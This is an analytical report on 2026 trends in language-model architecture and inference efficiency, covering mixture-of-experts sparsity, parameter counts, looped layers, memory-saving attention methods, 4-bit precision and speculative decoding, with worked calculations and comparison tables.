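Closed developers disclose very little about this. Google has described Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 as sparse mixtures of experts but has not given their total or active parameter counts. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b runs 4 of 128 experts per token. OpenAI's closed models may differ, but most closed frontier models are probably mixtures of experts too, since every developer pays for computation. The share of their parameters used for each token is unknown, and a closed developer with better networking could well have gone below 3 per cent.

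Developers still release dense models with around 30 billion parameters. Examples from 2026 include a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from Google, a 30-billion-parameter Granite from IBM, a model of nearly the same size from Meta and two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models from Alibaba. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 is nearly as large as the dense one but uses 3.8 billion parameters per token, about an eighth as many. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that Google offers the mixture for efficient local use and the dense model for maximum quality and easier further training, because mixtures of experts are harder to work with.

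Memory is probably another reason. If a model has to run on a single graphics card, the card's memory limits its total size, and leaving most of its parameters idle lowers quality. Small mixtures of experts fit this explanation, since many of them activate 10 to 20 per cent of their parameters for each token. Even so, some developers of small models are switching to mixtures of experts. Mistral's Small series went from a dense model with 24 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 119 billion in March 2026.

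### Total size, a trend that reversed

Growth in total parameter count, once among the most reliable-looking trends in AI, seems to have reversed in the leading closed models after GPT-4. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and unconfirmed reports put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 1.8 trillion. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. It inferred these figures largely from the models' speed and price, and warned that they could easily be off by a factor of two.

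The reversal is therefore likely but not proven, and it was not universal. Meta released a dense Llama 3.1 model in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, many more than its predecessors had.

The later growth is well documented because it happened in open-weight models. The largest of these grew from 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) to 1.04 trillion (Kimi K2), 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4-Pro) and 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3, July 2026), or about 2.5-fold a year. Kimi K3 is still the largest, and the ten other large designs the gallery has added since then have between 0.5 and 1.6 trillion parameters. Forecasts of the largest model and of the typical large model would therefore need different numbers.

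Sparsity made this growth possible without a proportional increase in computation per token. Kimi K2 has 54 per cent more parameters than DeepSeek V3 but 13 per cent fewer active ones. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion. Kimi K3 is about seven times the size of the dense Llama 3.1 but uses about a quarter as many parameters per token.

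Total size has become a poor guide to the cost of running a model, and the number of active parameters does not follow a steady trend across generations. K3 has three times as many active parameters as K2. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but attributes the gain to the whole architecture together with better data and training, so the figure does not show how much the extra active parameters contributed.

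### Running the same layers twice

A few recent models, called looped models, send each token through some of their layers more than once. This adds computation without adding parameters, whereas a mixture of experts adds parameters with little extra computation.

NVIDIA's looped model from October 2026 has 4 billion parameters and 36 distinct layers. A token passes through the first 8 layers once, the next 20 twice, and the last 8 once, for a total of 56 steps. Inkling 2 Mini, from November, has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, for a total of 48 steps. It is also a mixture of experts, with 3.4 billion distinct active parameters. Because a token uses some of these repeatedly, it takes about as much computation as 5.4 billion active parameters used once each, or about 60 per cent more.

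Z.ai's GLM-5.4, also from November, applies the idea at about 750 billion parameters. It has 78 layers and runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so each token goes through 106 layer steps. A second pass would normally produce its own keys and values and enlarge the KV cache. GLM-5.4 avoids most of this growth because the second pass reuses keys and values selected during the first and adds only a window of 128 recent tokens.

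Looping has a clear appeal where memory is the tightest constraint, as it is on phones and in very large models. But the evidence is too thin to call it a durable trend. The gallery's 2026 entries include only one looped model besides these three, a 4-billion-parameter model from July that runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice. None of the four has a successor yet, so nobody knows whether any developer will keep the feature. GLM-5.4 is the only large model among them. Three of the models use two passes and the other uses three, so there is no trend in the number of passes to extrapolate.

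Developers could instead use the computation that looping requires to activate more experts or to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The case for looping would be stronger if tests by several developers showed that it works better than these alternatives at equal computation. Until then, the most informative evidence will be whether Z.ai and NVIDIA keep the loops in their next main releases.

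## Attention that needs less memory and computation

When the text is short, most of the computation for each token comes from the active parameters. Attention needs more computation and memory in a long text, because the number of attention scores and the size of the KV cache both grow with the text's length. Developers have found at least seven ways to reduce this computation and memory use, and many models combine several.

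### The size of the KV cache

For every token, each layer stores a key and a value for each of its KV heads, the heads that have their own keys and values. The memory per token is therefore

bytes per token = 2 × L × H × d × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of KV heads, d the width of a head and b the number of bytes per value. The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value.

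A model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head width of 128 and 2-byte values needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, of KV cache per token. Raschka's gallery lists the same figure for Tencent's Hy3-preview, an 80-layer model from April 2026. At 1,048,576 tokens, a common context window among the large models of late 2026, the cache takes up 320 GiB. Because this length is 1,024 × 1,024 tokens, the full cache size in GiB always equals the per-token size in KiB.

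Models have had large caches per token from the start. GPT-2, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, needs 300 KiB per token at the same precision, almost as much as the 80-layer model. But GPT-2 accepted only 1,024 tokens, so its cache never exceeded 300 MiB.

When a processor serves many users at once, they can share the experts it has loaded, but each conversation still needs its own cache, except for the part covering any opening text it shares with other conversations. The processor also has to read the cache again for every token it generates. At a memory speed of 10 terabytes per second, reading a 320 GiB cache takes about 34 milliseconds, which would limit the conversation to about 29 tokens per second even if nothing else took any time.

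Computation also grows with the length of the text. In full attention, the first token needs one score per head, the second needs two, and the nth needs n. A text of n tokens therefore needs n(n+1)/2 scores per head, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000. Doubling the length roughly doubles the number of scores for the next token and quadruples the number for the whole text.

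### Storing fewer numbers per token

The most common remedy is grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. If each of the 80-layer model's 64 query heads had separate keys and values, the model would need 2.5 MiB per token to store them. Sharing 8 sets among the heads cuts this to 320 KiB. The heads in a group can still use different queries, but they must compare them with the same keys. GQA does not reduce the number of attention scores, because each of the 64 query heads still computes its own.

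Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek developed, stores one short vector per token in each layer. Learned matrices turn this vector into keys and values for all the heads. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 61 such layers and stores 68.6 KiB per token, or 576 numbers per layer. A layer with 8 KV heads of width 128 stores 2,048 numbers per token. The drawback of MLA is that those 576 numbers have to hold all the information about a token that the heads might use.

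MLA mainly saves memory. Zyphra's small ZAYA1-8B model also saves computation by calculating attention directly on compressed queries, keys and values. Raschka notes that this method did better than MLA at similar compression in Zyphra's own experiments, but no large model in his gallery uses it.

### Looking at less of the text

GQA and MLA shrink the cache by a constant factor, so a text twice as long still needs twice the memory. Sliding-window attention limits the cache's size. In a layer with a window of w tokens, each token attends only to the w most recent ones, so the software can discard the keys and values of older tokens. For a text of n tokens, the number of attention scores falls from about n²/2 to about n × w.

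A sliding-window layer has no direct access to anything outside its window, so developers mix these layers with global layers, which attend to the whole text. Most of Google's Gemma 4 models have five sliding-window layers for each global one, Xiaomi's largest model has six, and Meta's large model has about three. Windows range from 128 tokens at Xiaomi to 4,096 in Arcee AI's Trinity.

Beam stores 4 KiB per token in each layer. Its 43 sliding-window layers each keep only 512 tokens and together need less than 0.1 GiB, while its 9 global layers need 36 GiB for a million tokens. Full attention in all 52 layers would need 208 GiB. Computation falls in a similar proportion, but at that length the global layers still need about 116 billion operations per token, two and a half times as many as Beam's active parameters.

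DeepSeek Sparse Attention chooses tokens by their content instead of their distance. Its indexer has small queries and keys of its own and gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, wₜⱼ is a weight computed from the current token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is one in 64 for a text of 131,072 tokens.

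DeepSeek added this mechanism to a model it had already trained (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate the weights that full attention produced. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

The comparison was unusually clean because the old and new models differed in architecture only in their attention and went through the same post-training. DeepSeek found that the two performed similarly on standard benchmarks and in users' votes between anonymous answers. On an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the new model, which uses sparse attention, scored four points higher. However, its extra training used the same mix of data that DeepSeek had used to extend the older model's context, which may have hidden a small loss from the sparse attention.

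Sparse selection saves no cache memory. Any earlier token might be selected later, so the software has to keep them all in the cache, along with the indexer's keys. When a version of Kimi K3 released in November 2026 replaced full attention with sparse selection in K3's 24 MLA layers, the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token.

The indexer also still compares the current token with all earlier ones. If the indexer in V3.2 has the same dimensions as the one in V3.2's successor (64 heads with a width of 128), it would perform about a trillion operations per token at a million tokens, compared with 74 billion for the model's 37 billion active parameters. The indexer would then account for most of the computation, although it accounts for little in a text of ordinary length.

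### Merging tokens before storing them

DeepSeek V4-Pro reduces both the cache and the indexer's work by merging neighbouring tokens. About half its layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, using a weighted average that also draws on the previous 4. The indexer then selects 1,024 of these entries for attention. The other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the resulting entries, only 8,192 for a text of a million tokens. Every layer also attends to the latest 128 tokens in their original form.

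DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 per cent of its cache. Calculations from the two models' dimensions roughly agree. With 2-byte values, V3.2 would store about 84 KiB per token and V4-Pro about 9.6 KiB, or 11 per cent as much. A count of the main operations, again assuming equal indexer dimensions, gives about 1.16 trillion for V3.2 and 300 billion for V4-Pro, or 26 per cent as many. This saving in computation comes from the indexer, which runs in half as many layers and compares the current token with a quarter as many entries.

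DeepSeek also says V4's cache is about 2 per cent of the size of the cache in a common GQA design with 8 KV heads. At equal precision, V4-Pro's cache would be about 4 per cent of that size. The further reduction comes from storing most values in one byte instead of two.

The effect of compressed attention on quality is harder to judge. The smaller V4 model outperforms V3.2 on most benchmarks before post-training, but DeepSeek also changed the training data, the optimiser and the residual path. Raschka points out that DeepSeek published no ablations, which test a model with one change removed at a time. The results show that a strong model can use compressed attention, but not how much accuracy it loses by merging tokens.

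Compression also makes the software more complicated. DeepSeek saves caches to disk to avoid reprocessing opening text that many requests share. Keeping the uncompressed window entries for every token would take about eight times as much space as keeping the compressed ones. DeepSeek therefore built three storage schemes, and the ones that save more space require more recomputation.

### Replacing the cache with a running summary

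A linear-attention layer stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix, called the state, instead of keeping a list of them. It updates the state with each new token. In the simplest version, the layer adds the product of the token's key and value to the state, and later reads the state by multiplying it with a query. Each token therefore takes the same amount of computation at the start of a text as it does after a million tokens.

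Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, and Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention correct the state instead of only adding to it:

S′ = αₜSₜ₋₁

Sₜ = S′ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − S′ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Here S is the state, and α is a decay factor that lets old information fade. S′ᵀkₜ is the value the state currently returns for the new token's key, so the bracket contains the error, and β sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose the state returns 5 for a key of length one and the new value is 8. With β = 0.5, the state will return 6.5 for that key after this update.

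Gated DeltaNet has one decay factor per head, while Kimi Delta Attention has one for each row of the state, which lets some information fade faster than the rest. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the base model of a Russian-language assistant, compares the two in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. This test does not show how either method compares with full attention.

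A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information. If keys and values have a width of 128, a head's state contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Values stored under two different keys avoid interfering with each other only if the keys are perpendicular, and at most 128 keys of this width can be mutually perpendicular. In a long text, new information therefore has to blend with old information or overwrite it. Raschka says that Alibaba keeps one attention layer in every four because DeltaNet retrieves information less precisely than attention does.

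NVIDIA's Nemotron models use Mamba-2, which also has a fixed-size state but updates it with a learned filter. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 48 Mamba-2 layers and only 12 attention layers, and its cache grows by 12 KiB per token.

Moonshot first tested Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. According to the survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Moonshot found the best balance with three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each full-attention layer. The survey also reports that this mixture outperformed full attention, although the model needed some full-attention layers to carry information across the whole text.

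Replacing three layers in four removes 75 per cent of the growing cache, and replacing seven in eight removes 87.5 per cent. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites similar reductions of 75 to 90 per cent from Moonshot and MiniMax, and generation more than six times as fast at a million tokens. Moonshot later used the same ratio in Kimi K3, whose cache needs 27 KiB per token, compared with 68.6 KiB in K2.5, even though K3 has nearly three times as many parameters.

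### Sharing between layers

Layers can also share their caches. In Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a small model for phones, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute keys and values. Each of the other 20 computes its own queries but reuses the keys and values of an earlier layer of the same type. Raschka calculates that this saves 2.7 GB of memory with a context of 128,000 tokens. Sharing makes the model less flexible, but researchers who tested the method on small models found little loss.

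A 552-billion-parameter model from September 2026 combines key-value sharing with a form of DeepSeek's compressed attention. It processes text through 20 encoder layers and then 20 decoder layers, which take their long-range keys and values from the encoder's final output. Its cache grows by 3.125 KiB per token, the least of any 2026 model in Raschka's gallery.

Models with sparse selection can also share the indexer's choices between layers. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reuses each full selection in the next three layers, so it runs the indexer in only about a quarter of its layers. Models from Tencent, Mistral and Meituan also reuse selections across layers.

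### The same aim by different methods

Attention designs have become varied. Of the 101 cards in Raschka's September 2026 count, 65 have GQA or a close relative, 27 mix sliding-window and global layers, 24 have MLA, and 22 have linear or recurrent layers. Eight use learned sparse selection from DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax, and two use DeepSeek V4's compression. The categories overlap because many models combine methods. Only three cards, including GPT-2's, have classic attention with separate keys and values for every head.

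The table shows how much the cache grows per token in ten models from 2026, assuming 2-byte values. All figures except Beam's come from the gallery.

| Model | Release | Attention | Cache growth per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy3-preview | April | GQA over the full text in every layer | 320 KiB |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March | GQA over the full text in every layer | 248 KiB |
| MiniMax M3 | June | GQA, with sparse selection in 57 of 60 layers | 120 KiB |
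| GLM-5.2 | June | MLA with sparse selection | 93 KiB |
| Kimi K2.5 | January | MLA over the full text in every layer | 68.6 KiB |
| Beam | October | 43 sliding-window layers, 9 global | 36 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | July | 69 linear layers, 24 MLA | 27 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | 48 Mamba-2 layers, 12 GQA | 12 KiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 34 linear layers, 11 MLA with sparse selection | 11.7 KiB |
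| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | Merged tokens, partly with sparse selection | 9.6 KiB |

The gallery lists Beam at 208 KiB because it counts sliding-window layers as if they kept every token. The same method inflates the gallery's highest figure for 2026, 850 KiB for Google's dense Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, because 50 of that model's 60 layers use sliding windows.

Some models still need large caches. IBM's dense Granite 4.1, from April 2026, uses GQA over the full text in all 64 layers and needs 256 KiB of cache per token. A dense 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in October, needs 208 KiB per token and accepts up to 524,288 tokens.

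Developers have used much of the saving in cache per token to lengthen context windows, so a conversation that fills the window may need more memory than before. MiniMax M2.7 needs 48 GiB at its limit of 204,800 tokens, while M3 needs 120 GiB at about a million. The maximum cache size rose from 21 GiB in GLM-5.1 to 93 GiB in GLM-5.2.

### Changes of course at MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax has tried three kinds of attention in its main models since 2025. Its M1 model combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a simple form of linear attention. In October 2025, the company returned to full attention in every layer with M2. MiniMax (2025) explained in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that, in a large production system, efficient attention still had "some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention.

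MiniMax had tested the alternatives first. They weakened the model's ability to connect separate clues across a long document, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. The tests included mixtures with sliding windows, jianyuh (2026) reports in *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2*.

MiniMax wrote in its post that it was still working on the problem, but some readers took the decision as proof that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025) objected that MiniMax had not said this. Its author had an interest in the answer because his own team was building hybrid models, but MiniMax's post supports his objection.

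M3 followed in June 2026 with sparse selection in most layers, and its successor used it in every layer. In a diagram described in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), MiniMax claimed that at a million tokens the new attention processes input 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast.

MiniMax therefore returned to attention that needs less computation, but used a different method from the one it had abandoned. M1's linear layers blended old tokens into a fixed-size state, whereas M3 keeps the keys and values of every token and can still retrieve any of them. This may be why MiniMax accepted sparse selection after its earlier tests had gone badly. Because M3 keeps every token's keys and values, selection did not shrink the cache. M3's cache takes about half as much memory per token as M2.7's because each layer stores half as many numbers.

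Z.ai also appears to have reversed course. GLM-5.2 used MLA with sparse selection in all 78 layers. In August 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash replaced about three-quarters of these layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which reduced the cache to 11.7 KiB per token. GLM-5.4, released in November, returned to MLA with sparse selection in every layer, and its cache takes an estimated 93 KiB per token.

But the two later models serve different purposes. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, while GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion and succeeds GLM-5.2. Z.ai may prefer linear layers for a cheaper model and sparse selection for its flagship, so the difference between them is weaker evidence that the company changed its mind than MiniMax's return to full attention. It does show that a method in a developer's newest small model may not appear in its next large one.

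### How specific a forecast can be

Forecasts that name a particular mechanism have a poor record. DeepSeek went from MLA to sparse selection and then to merged tokens in less than two years. Moonshot replaced most of its MLA layers with linear ones, and InclusionAI moved from Lightning Attention to Kimi Delta Attention. Alibaba has changed less. It used Gated DeltaNet in its Qwen models from Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.8, but in an experimental model from August 2026 it replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones.

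The broader trend away from using full attention in every layer is much more consistent. Among the gallery's 2026 models with at least 500 billion parameters, only Kimi K2.5 and its refreshes still use full attention in every layer, and Moonshot stopped doing so with K3. All the others restrict, compress or replace full attention in most layers, but they still have some way to reach the whole text, through global layers, selected tokens or merged entries.

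There is moderate evidence that the cache per token will keep shrinking in large models. The cache per token fell between generations at DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent, but it stayed at 120 KiB in M3's successor and rose slightly in the sparse version of Kimi K3. The reductions also varied widely, with a 13 per cent drop between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 and a drop of almost 90 per cent between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4-Pro.

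Large closed models probably avoid full attention in most layers too, since their developers face the same memory and computation demands. For the next generation or two, a forecaster can assume that large models will combine more efficient attention in most layers with some access to the whole text. A single developer can still go back to full attention for a generation if the more efficient method fails its tests, as MiniMax did with M2.

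## Lower numerical precision and drafting several tokens at once

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run without changing its main layers. They can store each number in fewer bits, which makes each read from memory smaller, or have the system guess several tokens ahead, so that each read produces more text.

### How a few bits can represent a weight

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, some bits for its exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest for its mantissa, which holds the digits. The standard 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, keeps the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers the same range with less precision. A common 8-bit format has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. The 4-bit format has 2 and 1, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

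To represent weights with this short list of values, the software divides them into blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.3, dividing by a scale of 0.05 turns it into 6. A weight of 0.11 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2 and is restored as 0.10, while a weight of 0.01 rounds to zero. If the block also contained a weight of 3, the scale would have to be 0.5, and 0.11 would round to zero too. One outlier can therefore cause the small weights in its block to round to zero, and smaller blocks reduce the number of weights affected.

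The two main 4-bit formats differ in block size and scale precision. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 values and allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, it would round the scale of 0.05 up to 0.0625, and the largest weight would become 0.25. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 values and more precise scales. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

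A model with DeepSeek V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take 3.2 terabytes of memory in BF16 and 0.85 terabytes in MXFP4. At a memory speed of 10 terabytes per second, reading the 49 billion active parameters for one token would take 9.8 milliseconds in BF16 and 2.6 milliseconds in MXFP4.

Lower precision also speeds up arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), its GB200 chips multiply matrices twice as fast in 8 bits as in BF16 and four times as fast in 4 bits. On the newer GB300, 4-bit multiplication is six times as fast as BF16. The 6-bit formats are no faster than the 8-bit ones on either chip, so using 6 bits instead of 8 would save memory but no computing time.

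### From 8-bit training to 4-bit weights

DeepSeek pretrained V3, released in December 2024, with most matrix multiplications in 8-bit precision. In trials on two smaller models, it found that the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of that in BF16 training.

The next step was to store weights at lower precision. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with its expert weights in MXFP4 and the rest in higher precision. Compressing the experts saves the most memory because they hold most of a sparse model's parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November 2025 with expert weights stored as 4-bit integers.

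Rounding a finished model to 4 bits is simple but can damage it. Moonshot instead used quantization-aware training, in which the model adapts to the rounding during its later training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how this works for V4's expert weights. The optimiser keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. Before each step, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits, and the model computes its output with the rounded values. The gradient then updates the master copy as if the weights had not been rounded. Small updates add up in the master copy until a weight rounds to a different 4-bit value.

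DeepSeek converts the 4-bit weights to 8 bits for the arithmetic in training, which let it reuse its 8-bit training software. The conversion loses nothing as long as the scales of neighbouring blocks are not too far apart. When the model generates attempts for reinforcement learning, it runs on the 4-bit weights, so it behaves as it will for customers. V4 also uses 4 bits to compare queries and keys in its attention indexer. DeepSeek reduced the resulting scores from 32 to 16 bits, which doubled the speed of selection while still finding 99.7 per cent of the entries.

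The loss in quality from 4-bit weights is hard to establish for released models. OpenAI and Moonshot ran their published benchmarks on the 4-bit versions, so the scores don't show how much better the models would be in 16 bits. Moonshot described its version as lossless. MiniMax also used quantization-aware training for M3's successor in October 2026.

### Pretraining in 4 bits

Training a model in 4 bits from the start is harder, because rounding errors affect the gradients as well as the weights. The drop in quality is better documented, however, because researchers have trained the same model in two precisions and compared the losses. After NVIDIA's 2025 experiments, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best techniques from several methods. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of MXFP4, an open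 format, at the chipmaker AMD.

| Test | Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Final increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, NVFP4 | 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 8-bit | Slightly over 1.5% |
| NVIDIA, NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | About 1.5% |
| NVIDIA, MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | About 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
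| Agrusa and colleagues, NVFP4 | 30 billion, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| Wang and colleagues, MXFP4 | 20 billion, mixture of experts | 2.1 billion | BF16 | 0.2% |

The AMD result looks best but comes from by far the shortest run. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and weaker methods often looked better at first. Wang and colleagues also simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older chips, so their test provides no evidence about speed.

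All three teams had to counteract rounding errors. One remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.2 up to 3 with a probability of 20 per cent and down to 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.2. Rounding to the nearest value would always give 2, and over many steps such errors could push the gradients in one direction. Another remedy is to mix the values in a block with a random rotation before rounding, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours. Some weights also flip back and forth between two 4-bit values while the master copy barely moves. Wang and colleagues periodically reset these weights to their current 4-bit value, which reduced the extra training steps needed to reach a target loss from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

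No remedy has made it safe to use 4 bits in every layer. When Agrusa and colleagues tried this with their 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens. In their full runs they kept the last 15 per cent of the layers in BF16.

NVIDIA left 16 per cent of the linear layers in its 12-billion-parameter model in BF16, which reduces the gain in speed considerably. If the other linear layers ran at twice the 8-bit speed and these at half of it, together they would take 0.84/2 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.74 of the time they take in 8 bits, a speed-up of about 1.35. A small increase in loss can cancel such a gain, because matching the original loss takes more tokens. NVIDIA needed 36 per cent more tokens to close a gap in loss of about one percentage point between MXFP4 and NVFP4. If closing the gap to 8-bit training took as many extra tokens, 4-bit training would save no time on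 a GB200. On the GB300, the same calculation gives a larger speed-up of about 1.67.

The practical damage may also be smaller than the loss suggests. The 4-bit version of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 per cent for the 8-bit version. It averaged almost three points lower on coding tests, which NVIDIA thinks may be noise. Switching to BF16 near the end of training also narrows the gap in loss. NVIDIA has since used its 4-bit format, NVFP4, to pretrain two released models, Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, though it also sells the chips for 4-bit training.

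### Why precision cannot keep falling

The 4-bit weights of gpt-oss came eight months after V3's 8-bit training. This is a weak basis for projecting a rate of halving, because it compares arithmetic in training with storage in a finished model. Such a rate would have led to 2-bit weights by April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4 with 4-bit experts.

The remaining savings are also limited. A 2-bit number can take only four values, and with NVFP4's blocks and scales it would need 2.5 bits of storage, 44 per cent less than the 4.5 bits NVFP4 uses. Even if one bit per weight were enough and the scales took no space, memory would fall only by a factor of 4.5 compared with NVFP4.

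Studies of scaling laws suggest that loss of quality will stop developers from lowering precision further before storage reaches that point. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues found that training in lower precision has the same effect as removing some of the model's parameters. They also found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more data it was trained on, until additional pretraining data makes the rounded model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar finding by Ouyang and colleagues, that low-bit rounding harms fully trained models more than undertrained ones. These findings count against rounding frontier models after training, since developers train them on trillions of tokens.

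The studies differ on how the best precision changes with scale. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training larger models in lower precision may use computation best. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that the best precision rises with the computing budget, and that at low precision there is a limit to how much training data helps. Larger models and smaller blocks raise that limit. Both results are consistent with large models tolerating low precision, but neither supports a steady fall in precision as budgets grow.

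Over the next generation or two, expert weights will most likely stay at about 4 bits while developers move more of the training arithmetic, attention and KV cache to that precision. Once they have, chip performance per dollar will lose one of its sources of growth.

### Drafting tokens and checking them together

A processor normally reads a model's active parameters from memory once for every token it generates. With few users, it spends most of its time waiting for this data, so it could process several tokens in almost the same time as one. But it cannot start generating the next token until it has finished the current one.

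Speculative decoding gets around this with a drafter that uses little compute to guess the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in a single pass. In an example from *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the drafter proposes five tokens, and the main model accepts the first three and rejects the fourth. The software discards the fourth and fifth and samples a replacement for the fourth from the main model's corrected probabilities, so one pass of the main model produces four tokens.

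The acceptance rule preserves the main model's probabilities. If the drafter gives "capes" a probability of 0.5 and the main model gives it 0.4, the software accepts a drafted "capes" 80 per cent of the time. The word then appears with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, matching the main model. If the main model gives the word a higher probability than the drafter does, the software always accepts it, and the words chosen to replace rejected drafts make up the difference. Customers get text of the same quality faster, whereas rounding the weights can make the text worse.

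Let a be the probability that the main model accepts a drafted token, and k the number of tokens drafted. Every pass yields at least one token. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on, so the expected yield is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this gives (1 − 0.328)/0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Drafting eight tokens raises this only to 4.3, and the limit for any draft length is 1/(1 − a), which is 5.

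The speed-up is smaller than the yield because drafting takes time. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) divides the yield by 1 + kc, where c is the time needed to draft one token as a fraction of the time for one pass of the main model. If c is 0.05, drafting four tokens gives a speed-up of 2.8 when the acceptance rate a is 0.8, but only 1.6 when a is 0.5. Drafting eight tokens at a = 0.5 would reduce the speed-up to 1.4.

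The formula treats each acceptance as independent and equally likely, which *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes as a simplification. It also assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one, which may not be true for a mixture of experts. Five tokens routed independently through a typical V4-Pro layer would use about 29 different routed experts instead of 6, so the processor would read almost five times as many expert weights. The extra reading matters less when many users share the system, because their tokens already require most of the experts. But with enough users, the processor has no idle time, and checking wrong guesses takes capacity from other conversations.

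### Draft heads in 2026 models

The drafter can be a separate small model or part of the main one. In multi-token prediction, developers train extra output layers, or heads, to predict tokens further ahead from the main model's internal vectors. Raschka says these predictions also provide a training signal, so the heads can help even if nobody uses them to generate text. A drawback, according to *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), is that all the heads run in the same pass. The software therefore has to set the draft length before the first guess is available, while a drafter that works token by token can stop early.

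DeepSeek V3 made one such extra prediction. DeepSeek reported that the main model accepted it 85 to 90 per cent of the time and that text generation became 1.8 times as fast. That speedup fits the formula, which gives a yield of 1.85 to 1.9 tokens for k = 1 before accounting for drafting time. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash drafts three tokens and generates 100 tokens per second, compared with 33 for DeepSeek V3.2, but it also has less than a third as many active parameters, which alone could explain the difference in speed.

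Raschka's gallery lists draft heads or multi-token prediction in 2026 models from at least eleven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, InclusionAI, Meituan, MiniMax, NVIDIA, StepFun, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai. The cards for Kimi K3, Beam and the large models from Meta and Mistral list neither. This is only weak evidence that these models run without a drafter, because some cards omit it and a provider can add one later.

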